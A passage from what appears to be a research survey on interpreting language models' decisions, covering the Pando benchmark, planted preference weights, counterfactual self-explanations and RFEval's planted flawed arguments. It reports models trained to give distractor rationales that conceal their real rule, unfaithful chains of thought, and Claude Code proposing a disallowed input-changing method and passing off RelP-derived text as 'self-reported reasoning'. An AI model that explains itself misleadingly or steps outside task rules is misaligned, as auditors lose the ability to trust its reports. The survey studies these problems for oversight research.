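An agent can identify the right fields and still predict badly because it has the wrong thresholds or combines the fields in the wrong way. Zhong and colleagues therefore also compare the fields in the agent's rule with those that affect the model's decisions. The field F1 score combines precision (the share of named fields that are correct) with recall (the share of correct fields that the agent named):

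F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In one published example, the planted rule uses colour, horsepower and drivetrain. The agent's rule was to buy white cars with front-wheel drive. This rule uses two of the three correct fields and no incorrect ones, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The agent predicted 75% of the remaining decisions correctly.

Distractor rationales did more damage on F1, lowering it from 64.2% with the examples alone to 56.2%. True rationales raised it from 60.1% to 80.5%. RelP scored between 75.6% and 78.4% for all three types of model.

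The next table shows accuracy, then F1, for the no-rationale models. The last column roughly estimates the accuracy of an observer who knows every test in the tree and has to learn only the decisions at the ends of the branches.

| Depth of tree | Examples alone | With relevance patching | Accuracy if all tests were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 / 92.5 | 96.6 / 98.6 | 100 |
| 2 | 83.9 / 75.5 | 90.4 / 90.2 | 97 |
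| 3 | 64.5 / 44.5 | 70.9 / 67.9 | 87 |
| 4 | 57.2 / 34.0 | 60.8 / 56.7 | 74 |

A tree of depth 4 has 16 branch ends, so ten examples cannot reach them all. If each end is equally likely, the chance that a new input reaches an end that no example reached is (15/16)¹⁰, or 0.52. The observer would have to guess the answer for those inputs, so its accuracy would be about 0.48 + 0.52 ÷ 2 = 0.74.

This partly explains why RelP's lead in F1 grows from 6.1 points at depth 1 to 22.7 at depth 4, while its lead in accuracy shrinks from 6.5 points at depth 2 to 3.6 at depth 4. With so few examples, knowing the fields is not enough to predict decisions. The agent also scored well below 74%, so it must have missed many of the tests themselves. At depth 4, copying the decision from the most similar example scored 59.0%, higher than GPT-5.1 given only the examples.

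RelP helps most when there are few examples. With three examples, it led by about 10 points on models with false or missing rationales. Zhong and colleagues tried up to 50 examples and found that the gaps narrowed but the ranking of methods stayed the same.

Depth is an imperfect guide to difficulty. Zhong and colleagues state that every rule depends on exactly as many fields as its depth, but random branch ends can make a test irrelevant. Consider a tree that tests condition and then price. It has four ends, and if they are about the same size, two must be "yes" and two "no". There are six ways to arrange this:

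- In two of them, price makes no difference, because both ends for used cars agree and so do both ends for new cars.
- In another two, price has the same effect on used and new cars, so condition matters only if the two price limits differ.
- In the remaining two, price has opposite effects on used and new cars, so both fields matter.

Between one third and two thirds of depth-2 rules should therefore reduce to a single field. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 20 of Pando's depth-2 car rules and found that 10 of them each matched a single-field rule exactly on the sampled inputs. The average accuracy at depth 2 thus combines results on very easy rules with results on hard ones. The F1 scores avoid this problem because Zhong and colleagues count a field as relevant only if changing it alters the decision more than 1% of the time.

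### Why most of the tools added little

A useful tool should give a field a higher score when it is in the planted rule than when it is not. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 80 car models, using the five fields that have two possible values. They calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores was explained by which field was being scored, what value it had, and whether it was in the rule. A result of 1 would mean that a factor explained all the variation.

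| Scores from | Which field | Field's value | In the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active features | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Sparse autoencoder, most distinctive features | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

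RelP's average score for condition was 9.0 when condition was in the rule and 2.5 when it was not. The logit lens's scores for condition were −3.3 and −4.0, and its scores for brand were around −10 in both cases. Someone relying on the logit lens would therefore conclude that condition matters more than brand for nearly every model, whatever the rule.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the tools show what information the model represents, while gradients and RelP show what it uses to decide. The evidence is convincing for the logit lens but weaker for sparse autoencoders, which the analysis scores by how often the descriptions of their features mention a field. A feature that carries the planted rule therefore gets no credit if its description is vague or wrong. In the version ranked by gradient, the descriptions almost never mentioned a car field. For the used BMW, one of the top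 features was described as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". The features may have contained useful information that the descriptions did not convey. The analysis does not cover circuit tracing.

### An automated search for a better agent

Zhong and colleagues then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, 25.5 hours to improve the agent, at a cost of about $600. Claude Code tried 78 versions on car models that had learned no rationale. The first version combined the model's rationales with plain gradients and was 78.0% accurate. Replacing the gradients with RelP took five minutes and raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

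Most later improvements changed how GPT-5.1 received and used the information. For example, Claude Code added a list of single-field rules that fitted the examples, and told GPT-5.1 to start with a simple rule and check it against every example. Claude Code discarded more than 45 other ideas, including sparse autoencoder features and attention weights.

| Models | Relevance patching: accuracy / F1 | Final agent: accuracy / F1 |
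|---|---|---|
| Cars, no rationale | 80.7 / 80.1 | 82.7 / 85.0 |
| Films and policy, no rationale | 79.2 / 77.5 | 80.6 / 80.5 |
| All scenarios, distractor rationale | 78.7 / 75.6 | 79.5 / 77.5 |

The accuracy gains are small and mostly within the margin of error. Telling GPT-5.1 to start simple also has a drawback. The final agent produced the rule about white cars with front-wheel drive and stopped at those two fields, even though its list showed that horsepower alone fitted eight of the ten examples.

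One of Claude Code's tricks undermines the rationales as evidence. If one field's RelP score is more than 1.5 times the next highest, the agent writes the start of the model's reply, naming that field, as in "yes, because the price". It then presents the completed sentence to GPT-5.1 as the model's "self-reported reasoning". Because the RelP scores determined which field the reply names, the rationale cannot independently confirm the RelP result.

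### Are the negative results safe?

In a later recap, *pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, one of the authors expresses more trust in the benchmark's negative results than in its positive ones, because Pando suits gradient methods unusually well. Each field corresponds to a few specific words, so an agent can add up the scores for those words. If a model based its decisions on the tone of a letter, there would be no such group of words to add up. The author argues that a tool that fails even under Pando's simple conditions is unlikely to work in a real audit.

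The negative results are also open to doubt. The sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing components came from the original Gemma model, and Zhong and colleagues did not adapt them to the fine-tuned copies. They gave cost and fairness as reasons, and noted that earlier studies did the same. The failures may therefore be due more to using these tools without adaptation than to the tools themselves.

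Fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary conversation. In the 80 no-rationale car models that Wang and colleagues tested, conversation quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original Gemma's. Retraining Gemma on the same 80 rules with DPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer the right answer over the wrong one, preserved much more of its general ability.

The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. For one depth-3 rule that depended mainly on brand, its accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.76 after retraining. On six BMWs that the model rejected, the brand name appeared among the top ten words across the layers 13 times before retraining and 64 times after. Wang and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and their results do not show that the logit lens would beat RelP on undamaged models. But the original result may partly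 reflect the training method. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers train their test models.

Zhong and colleagues had tried to protect Gemma's general abilities by mixing ordinary text into the training data, and the ranking of tools stayed much the same. This check is less reassuring because the mixed data made conversation worse in the samples that Wang and colleagues tested. The original Gemma scored 7.5 for conversation, while depth-1 models scored 6.7 with no mixing, 6.0 with instruction data and 4.7 with web text.

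Random variation is another reason not to read much into results for a single model. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP agent five times on one depth-3 model, and its accuracy ranged from 0.47 to 0.87 because GPT-5.1 proposed a different rule each time. On a depth-1 model, all five runs scored 1.00. Pando's main averages cover 240 models for each type of rationale, so they are much more stable.

### Random inputs and trained-in rationales

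The agents in Pando cannot choose which inputs to see. A real auditor could change the used BMW's condition to "new" and see whether the answer changes. Claude Code proposed changing inputs like this during its search, and Zhong and colleagues told it this was against the rules. The restriction makes the comparison between tools fair, but it leaves open whether RelP would add anything for an auditor who can test counterfactual inputs. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting agents choose their inputs as a next step, especially for deep trees, where random examples miss many branches.

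According to the recap, asking the no-rationale models for reasons sometimes revealed useful information, even though they were trained only on "yes" and "no" answers. Their rationales raised F1 from 61.6% to 65.7%. Later work with planted preference weights directly tests whether models can report rules that nobody trained them to describe.

The distractor rationales are also a special case, because Zhong and colleagues trained the models to write them and the models always answer first. RelP scores the input at the point where a model chooses "yes" or "no", before it has written any reasons, so RelP's good results on distractor-rationale models are partly due to the order of the text. These results do not show how RelP would perform on a chain of thought, where the reasoning comes first and can change the answer.

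Distractor rationales in Pando never mention a field from the planted rule, so they get the reason completely wrong. A misleading rationale that a model produces itself might combine a real factor with a false one, or give only half the reason, like "income above 50" in the loan example. It could be more misleading than Pando's distractors, because the labelled examples would partly support it.

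## Planted preference weights: whether a model can report its own rule

Pando's no-rationale models revealed a little about their rules when Zhong and colleagues asked for reasons, although nobody had trained them to describe those rules. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this ability directly in *Self-Interpretability*. They planted numerical preferences in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini using only examples of choices, then asked the models how much weight they gave to each factor.

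They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differ on the same five attributes, and the agent has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each one. A negative weight means that the agent prefers less of the attribute. The agent picks the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

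Each w is a weight, and each x is the option's position within the attribute's range, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The table works through one choice for Macbeth, with invented weights and condos. Positions are in brackets.

| Attribute and range | Weight | Condo A | Condo B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area, 500–2,500 sq ft | −40 | 2,000 (0.75) | 1,000 (0.25) | −30 | −10 |
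| Ceiling height, 8–14 ft | 80 | 9.5 (0.25) | 12.5 (0.75) | 20 | 60 |
| Walkability, 0–100 | 10 | 90 (0.9) | 40 (0.4) | 9 | 4 |
| Natural light, 0–10 | −70 | 8 (0.8) | 3 (0.3) | −56 | −21 |
| Quiet, 0–10 | 30 | 6 (0.6) | 5 (0.5) | 18 | 15 |
| **Score** | | | | **−39** | **48** |

Macbeth chooses B, a small, dark condo with high ceilings. Most buyers would probably prefer A, so Macbeth's preferences can't be guessed from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 50 choices per agent, 5,000 in all. The training data never included the preference weights.

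### Measuring the weights again

Like the trained networks in XAI-Units, a fine-tuned model may not follow the planted rule exactly. It might keep some of the usual preference for large condos, so its real weight for floor area is −10 instead of −40.

For this reason, Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights each model had actually learned. They gave it 50 new choices per agent, each in a separate conversation, and used logistic regression to find the five weights that best fit its answers. The regression uses the differences between the two options. In the condo example, the weighted differences add up to −87, which is A's score minus B's, so a model with Macbeth's weights should choose B. A single choice gives little information about any one weight, but many choices between different condos narrow down all five.

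The correlation between planted and learned weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Part of the shortfall from 1 may be measurement error, since 50 either-or answers give only a rough estimate of the five weights.

### How well the models reported their weights

To get the reports, Plunkett and colleagues showed each model ten more pairs of options per agent. They asked how heavily it weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, told it not to give its decision, and averaged the ten answers. They asked each question in a new conversation so the models could not infer their preferences from their earlier choices.

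| Correlation with the learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The planted weights themselves | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights, so general knowledge about what people like cannot explain the accuracy of the later reports. But a correlation of 0.54 means the later reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, so a user who relied on them could easily be wrong about a particular attribute.

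For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues gave each model one report of the planted weights for each of 50 agents and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the groups. They used the planted weights rather than the learned ones because the differences between the two probably reflect common sense, and they did not want the models to improve just by learning to report those differences. A model that reported every planted weight exactly would have scored only 0.84 or 0.87, so the scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are better than they look. The best published result for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

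### Preferences that nobody planted

In a third experiment, Plunkett and colleagues used 100 agents that had not appeared in training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, so the models had to infer what each agent would like. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights behind the models' choices from 100 choices per agent. They compared these estimates with the weights the models reported, before and after training the models on correct reports for the original agents. The correlation between estimated and reported weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

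The improvement shows that the training did more than help the models recall planted weights. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because these preferences are not random, so common sense could guide both the choices and the reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) suggest this explanation for a similar result in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, where all but the smallest model reported their weights better than chance before any fine-tuning. The training may also have taught GPT-4o to use the scale better, for example by giving more negative weights.

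One way to separate self-knowledge from common sense is to compare a model's account of itself with another model's account of it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues) replaced each model's verbal explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations had a normalised gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the family. This suggests some self-knowledge, but the other model's explanation provided most of the benefit.

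### Accurate reports without introspection

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices could have changed how the model chooses and, separately, stored a description of Macbeth's taste. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing, because the training makes the report accurate without the report depending on the process it describes. They compare it to a person who correctly says that they use a mental shortcut, but only because they read in a psychology book that people generally do.

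A model that relies on stored descriptions of its decisions may report them inaccurately in new situations, since training cannot cover every case. A report that depends on the decision process itself is more likely to stay accurate when that process changes.

The questions have the models answer as Macbeth, so a model could plausibly store "Macbeth likes high ceilings" as a description of a character and recall it like any other fact.

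Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but they do not accept it as proof of introspection. They require a report to depend on internal states that an observer could not infer from the input. Because the weights are random and the conversations are separate, an observer who sees only one conversation cannot infer the weights, but one who collects many choices can estimate them, as Plunkett and colleagues did. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its own processing. The experiment does not test this, or whether a model can report how it reached one particular decision, since the weights are stable preferences.

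### A replication that looks inside the models

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, whose internals they could examine. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on choices alone. All sizes learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between planted and learned weights, but only the 32B model showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The 4B and 8B models ended with negative correlations between reported and learned weights, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain.

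In a tuned version of the 32B model, good choices came long before accurate reports:

| Point in training | Planted and learned weights | Learned and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

These correlations are averages over characters, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for GPT-4o, which pool the weights of all the agents. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor, so the delay is not universal.

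The difference seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later checkpoint reacted five to six layers earlier in the network than the earlier checkpoint. They also trained a 14B model that reports its preferences poorly when training can change all 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more accurate, but training only later layers did not. They suspect that a model can describe its preferences only if they appear early enough in the network for its existing language abilities to use them.

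They then tested whether choices and reports share a mechanism. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small add-on for the early checkpoint and one for the late checkpoint. They scored how much each part of an add-on contributed to choices and to reports, and compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical patterns. Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups and for choices in the accurate reporters, while layer 49 mattered most for choices in the inaccurate ones.

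This is evidence against the simplest kind of causal bypassing, in which the model stores its preferences and a description of them separately. However, all the accurate reporters used the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones used the early checkpoint, so something else about the checkpoints could have caused the difference. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within the early checkpoint, similarity correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.197). A shared mechanism also does not meet Singh and colleagues' stricter condition, because a model could base both its choice and its report on the same stored fact about a character.

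### Finding the smallest change that flips a decision

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests self-knowledge differently. A model makes a prediction, then writes a counterfactual explanation, which is an altered input for which it would have given the opposite answer.

Mayne and colleagues did not plant a rule. They built three small datasets containing every combination of a few features, and had seven models answer every case. In the income dataset, 80 ages and 24 levels of education give 1,920 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000. With all of a model's answers on record, Mayne and colleagues could look up whether an altered input flipped the decision and which flip was nearest. They measured distance as the average change across features:

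distance = average of (change in feature ÷ range of feature)

Suppose a model predicts a low income for a person of 30, and the nearest case that flips the decision is the same person at 34. Changing the age to 32 is invalid because the prediction stays the same. Changing it to 40 is valid but alters the age more than necessary. Ages run from 17 to 96, so the distance for the change to 40 is (10/79 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.063. The nearest flip has a distance of 0.025, which leaves an excess distance of 0.038.

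One prompt asked the models only for a flip, and another asked for the smallest change that would produce one. The table gives averages over the seven models, with results for the first prompt before the slash. Excess distance covers only valid answers.

| Dataset | Valid | Excess distance | Found a nearest flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% / 36.3% | 0.127 / 0.019 | 8.5% / 18.1% |
| House prices | 95.6% / 19.6% | 0.363 / 0.026 | 0.04% / 12.4% |
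| Heart disease | 97.9% / 27.1% | 0.357 / 0.021 | 0.1% / 14.4% |

When the models could make any change, they usually made a much larger one than necessary. To push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the models were asked for the smallest change that would work, they usually changed too little.

Inconsistent decisions do not explain the failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid answers stayed invalid under every wording. Judging distance was not the main obstacle either, at least for o3, which identified the closest of four houses in every trial.

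A likelier cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to, and it often referred to some other model's decision boundary. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may need new training objectives to learn this skill. Training on counterfactual predictions comes up again with CHIVE.

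### Why the two results are compatible

Reporting weights requires much less precision than finding the smallest change. Suppose a model reports all of Macbeth's weights correctly, except that it gives −35 for natural light instead of −70. Its reported weights still correlate at 0.97 with the real ones. According to the reported weights, B beats A by 69.5 points, so changes to the ceiling heights worth 70 points should make Macbeth choose A. But the real gap is 87 points, so A would still lose by 17.

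A model can therefore identify roughly what matters to its decisions without being able to identify where they flip. The near-perfect validity of large changes is consistent with this, although common-sense knowledge that a bigger house costs more could also explain it. For a direct comparison, one could ask the models from Plunkett and colleagues for the smallest change to a condo that would reverse Macbeth's choice.

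Later studies suggest that the task and the size of the model both matter. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models could edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to flip their own classifications. The rate of successful flips rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edits generally stayed close to the original text. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship with a model's general ability. Film reviews may be easier because replacing "terrible" with "great" can flip a decision without any knowledge of a threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues did not measure whether a smaller edit would have worked.

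Asking the models to identify the reason for their answer before editing made their explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits came closer to the evidence that human annotators had marked, but a smaller share of them flipped the answer.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models medical exam questions and asked for the smallest realistic change that would make a particular different answer correct. Language models helped judge the attempts, and only 228 of 900 (25.3%) succeeded. In one failure, a model changed a patient with a bowel disease from a man to a woman, but the answer stayed the same. In one success, a model doubled a patient's weight, which doubled the correct dose of the blood thinner heparin. That change required arithmetic but no self-knowledge, so a valid counterfactual does not prove that a model knows its own rule.

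## RFEval: changing the reasoning and watching the answer

If a model's written reasoning drives its answer, changing the reasoning should change the answer. The corruption metrics in Causal Diagnosticity apply this idea to short rationales. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, apply it to reasoning models, which write a long draft before answering. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, insert a complete flawed argument and check whether the rest of the output responds to it coherently.

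### Planting a flawed argument

RFEval has 7,186 items in seven tasks, all adapted from existing datasets. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument for a wrong answer. In the maths task, o3 was told to commit to a mistake by the second or third sentence, never hedge, and stop just before the answer, so that the tested model had to draw the conclusion itself.

GPT-5 then screened the arguments and rejected any that were incoherent, too obviously wrong or not aimed at one particular wrong answer. This removed 1,313 of the original 8,499 items, including 36% of the code items. Eight graduate students reviewed 70 random items, two students per item. They judged at least 95% of the arguments valid in five of the tasks, but only 75% in maths and 65% in code.

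Han and colleagues run each model twice on every question, at temperature zero. The first run is normal. In the second, they insert the flawed argument just after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, and the model continues as if it had written the argument itself.

This requires control over the model's output, so the main results cover 12 open models. For commercial models, Han and colleagues tried putting the argument in an earlier turn of the conversation instead. One Claude model described the argument as the user's reasoning and corrected it, which was reasonable but shows that this setup tests something different.

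### From stances to a verdict

An output has up to three parts: the reasoning, an optional explanation after it, and the final answer. o3 labels each part with a stance, which is either the answer that part supports or "I don't know". For code, the stance of the final answer depends on test results instead, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every test. o3 also records whether each part identifies a specific flaw in the part before it.

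Let S(u) be the stance of a part u. The first run produces reasoning r₁, explanation e₁ and answer a₁. The second starts with the planted argument p, and the model adds r₂, e₂ and a₂. Two neighbouring parts connect properly if they agree or if the second openly corrects the first:

link(u, v) = 1 if S(u) = S(v), or if v names a flaw in u; otherwise 0

A run has stance consistency if all its links equal 1:

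consistency of run 1 = link(r₁, e₁) × link(e₁, a₁)

consistency of run 2 = link(p, r₂) × link(r₂, e₂) × link(e₂, a₂)

The planted argument has causal influence if the model's reasoning or answer changes between runs:

influence = 1 if S(r₂) ≠ S(r₁) or S(a₂) ≠ S(a₁); otherwise 0

The model is faithful on an item if both runs are consistent and influence is 1. Han and colleagues count only items for which S(p) ≠ S(r₁), because an argument for the stance the model already takes cannot show whether arguments change that stance.

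One published item is a maths question that asks for the shortest distance. In the first run, Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B supports option A, a distance of 4, in its reasoning, explanation and answer. The planted argument leads to option C, which is 16. In the second run, the model's output states that the question asks for the distance, not its square, and then supports A in all three parts again.

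Run 1 is consistent because every part supports A. Run 2 is also consistent, because the model names a flaw when it makes its only change of stance, from C to A. But its reasoning and answer are the same as in Run 1, so influence is 0 and the model is unfaithful on this item by the formula.

### Results

Across all models and tasks, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful, most often because the second run was inconsistent. This does not mean that half of ordinary answers come with false reasoning. Qwen3-32B passed the full test on only 73.3% of items, but 99% of its outputs were consistent when there was no planted argument.

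| Task | Faithful | Planted arguments judged valid | Failures: inconsistent second run | Failures: no causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.2% | 65% | 29.2% | 51.4% |
| Maths | 28.1% | 75% | 38.3% | 54.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 100% | 63.6% | 25.3% |
| Claims about tables | 57.9% | 95% | 66.3% | 19.4% |
| Accepting or rejecting papers | 58.0% | 100% | 55.3% | 22.1% |
| Logic | 58.3% | 95% | 68.3% | 25.2% |
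| Law | 70.2% | 100% | 58.4% | 24.9% |

Code and maths had the lowest scores and the weakest planted arguments, although the validity figures rest on only 20 judgements per task. A model may be less likely to follow a planted argument that isn't misleading.

Model size had no consistent effect on the score, which rose from 42.0% to 73.3% between the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3 but fell from 32.1% to 27.5% between the 20B and 120B versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

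Training after the initial stage mattered more. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, while the reinforcement learning in these models mainly rewards correct final answers. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the score from 60.1% to 46.3% for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B. Han and colleagues suggest that such rewards do nothing to keep the reasoning consistent with the answer. However, MiMo-7B with reinforcement learning alone scored 58.7%, close to the base model's 59.3%, so reinforcement learning does not always cause a large drop.

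The scores also depend on how finely the researchers divide the output. When Han and colleagues checked every step of the reasoning instead of treating it as one block, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 73.3% to 47.2%, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

### When the model corrects the planted error

The model in the distance item noticed a mistake, said so and gave the right answer. Most users would want this behavior, but it counts as a failure. The table shows how the formula treats a model that supported A in its first run and then received an argument for C.

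| Second run | Consistent | Causal influence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument and answers C | yes | yes | faithful |
| Names the error and answers A | yes | no | unfaithful |
| Names the error and answers B | yes | yes | faithful |
| Argues for A without naming the error | no | no | unfaithful |
| Accepts the argument but answers A | no | yes | unfaithful |

A model would score zero if it solved every problem and openly corrected every planted error, and 100% if it followed everything in its own reasoning, including the planted errors.

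In one published case labeled "faithful", DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B accepted a flawed planted argument and answered 2 instead of 3. The question asks in how many mathematical groups of a certain size four copies of any element add up to zero. The argument excludes a group in which two copies are enough, although four copies also give zero.

Han and colleagues present open self-correction as faithful. In their example, the planted argument claims that a confession is inadmissible if the suspect was not in custody. Mistral's Magistral-Small rejects this claim and chooses the right answer, an involuntary confession. But under the formula, this can count as faithful only if the model's reasoning or answer was different in the first run, so a model that catches the planted error and simply returns to its original position gets no credit.

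The definitions also imply that every output that fails only for lack of causal influence is an open correction. If influence is 0, r₂ has the same stance as r₁, which differs from the stance of p, so the link from p to r₂ can hold only if the model named a flaw. Han and colleagues instead describe these failures as changes in the reasoning that do not affect the answer, but under their formula, a change in the reasoning counts as influence.

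Lack of influence is the largest category of failure in code and maths. The figures do not show exactly how many of these failures are open corrections, because a model that silently returns to its first answer fails on both influence and consistency. Still, good error-checking probably explains some of the low scores in these tasks, and it may also explain some of the drop after reinforcement learning. Lack of influence accounts for 69.3% of failures in MiMo-7B with both kinds of training, compared with 38.4% with reinforcement learning alone.

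Reporting open corrections separately would solve much of this problem, but it would depend on recognising when a model has named a flaw, which is harder than recognising its stance. Agreement between human annotators was 0.70 for named flaws and 0.92 for stances on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. o3 agreed with them about equally well.

Inconsistency is better evidence of a problem, because a reader can't tell from the text why the model changed its answer. But some cases are less serious than the verdict suggests. In a legal item, a seller advertises an auction "without reserve" and then refuses a woman's $100 bid for a piano. Under the planted argument, he may reject any bid, so she loses. The smaller gpt-oss model also concludes that she loses, but it chooses an option with a slightly different reason, writing that the two options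 are basically the same idea. RFEval records a silent correction, even though both arguments reach the same wrong result.

The model began that reply with "We need...", as if starting over, but the planted argument opened with "Okay, let's see". For each gpt-oss model, more than 85% of inconsistencies occurred where the planted argument ended and the model's own text began. The models may have ignored the planted text because it did not resemble their own reasoning. If so, the test underestimates how much their own reasoning influences them.

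### What human labels measure

Researchers can also ask people to judge reasoning that a model wrote on its own, without a planted argument. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models on questions in logic, general knowledge, maths and biology. They marked over 300 as unfaithful. Some appeared to justify an answer chosen in advance, while others had steps with no real connection to the question or answer.

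RFEval acknowledges that nobody can observe the model's true reasoning, so its labels rely on visible signs. The most common sign was a skipped step (24% of unfaithful cases), followed by a one-sided explanation (20%). The annotators' final agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, but they had discussed their disagreements and discarded cases they could not settle. Their agreement also cannot show that they were right about the model, because a model may carry out a step internally without writing it down.

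*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that these labels are closely tied to whether the answer is correct. In the released data, 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains (69%) end in a wrong answer. The original paper gives 204 of 389 (52%), so the share depends on the version of the data.

Detection methods were scored by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Marking every chain with a wrong answer as unfaithful scored 0.696, higher than any of the purpose-built metrics, though it requires an answer key. Only GPT-4o-mini, which rated each chain without the key, did better, at 0.782.

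Angdembay and colleagues then tested correct and wrong answers separately:

| Method | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best purpose-built metrics | 0.63–0.67 | not detectably above chance |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The metrics therefore did not detectably help where most of the unfaithful chains were, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Two of the metrics that worked on correct answers did so only when Angdembay and colleagues reversed them. One deletes steps from the chain and treats a large change in the model's confidence as a sign of faithfulness. Used as intended, it scored 0.349 overall and 0.333 on correct answers, so it usually rated the unfaithful chain as more faithful. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a justification built around a fixed answer stops supporting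 that answer when a step is missing. This is similar to the objection that RFEval's causal influence condition also penalises a model that can recover from damage to its reasoning.

The human labels may be biased towards this result, because the annotators could probably see whether the answer was correct, and this may have influenced how they judged the reasoning. The benchmark's online guide also swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers until its maintainers fixed it in July 2026, so anyone who relied on it before then would have mixed up the two groups.

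### What constructed variants add

An annotator sees one finished chain of reasoning and has to guess whether it produced the answer. RFEval compares two runs with the same model, question and settings, so Han and colleagues can attribute a change in the answer to the argument they planted. They can also create many more cases than two experts could label.

But if the answer changes after an argument is planted, that shows only that reasoning can change the answer, not that the model's original reasoning produced its original answer. A model might choose answer A before writing anything, add a justification, and still follow a planted argument for answer C.

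Constructed cases may also differ from those that arise naturally. Angdembay and colleagues made one set of unfaithful reasoning chains by giving models the correct answer and telling them to justify it. The second set consisted of chains that never mentioned a hint in the prompt, even though the hint had changed the model's answer from wrong to right. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to distinguish each set from genuine reasoning.

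Instructed justifications were the easiest kind of unfaithful reasoning to produce, and probes could detect them in all seven models tested. But probes trained on them did not perform significantly better than chance on the human-labelled chains. Probes trained on hinted maths questions did somewhat better for Llama 3.1 8B, with an average AUROC of 0.616 on wrong answers, but failed for Qwen2.5 7B.

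### Training a decision to follow its rationale

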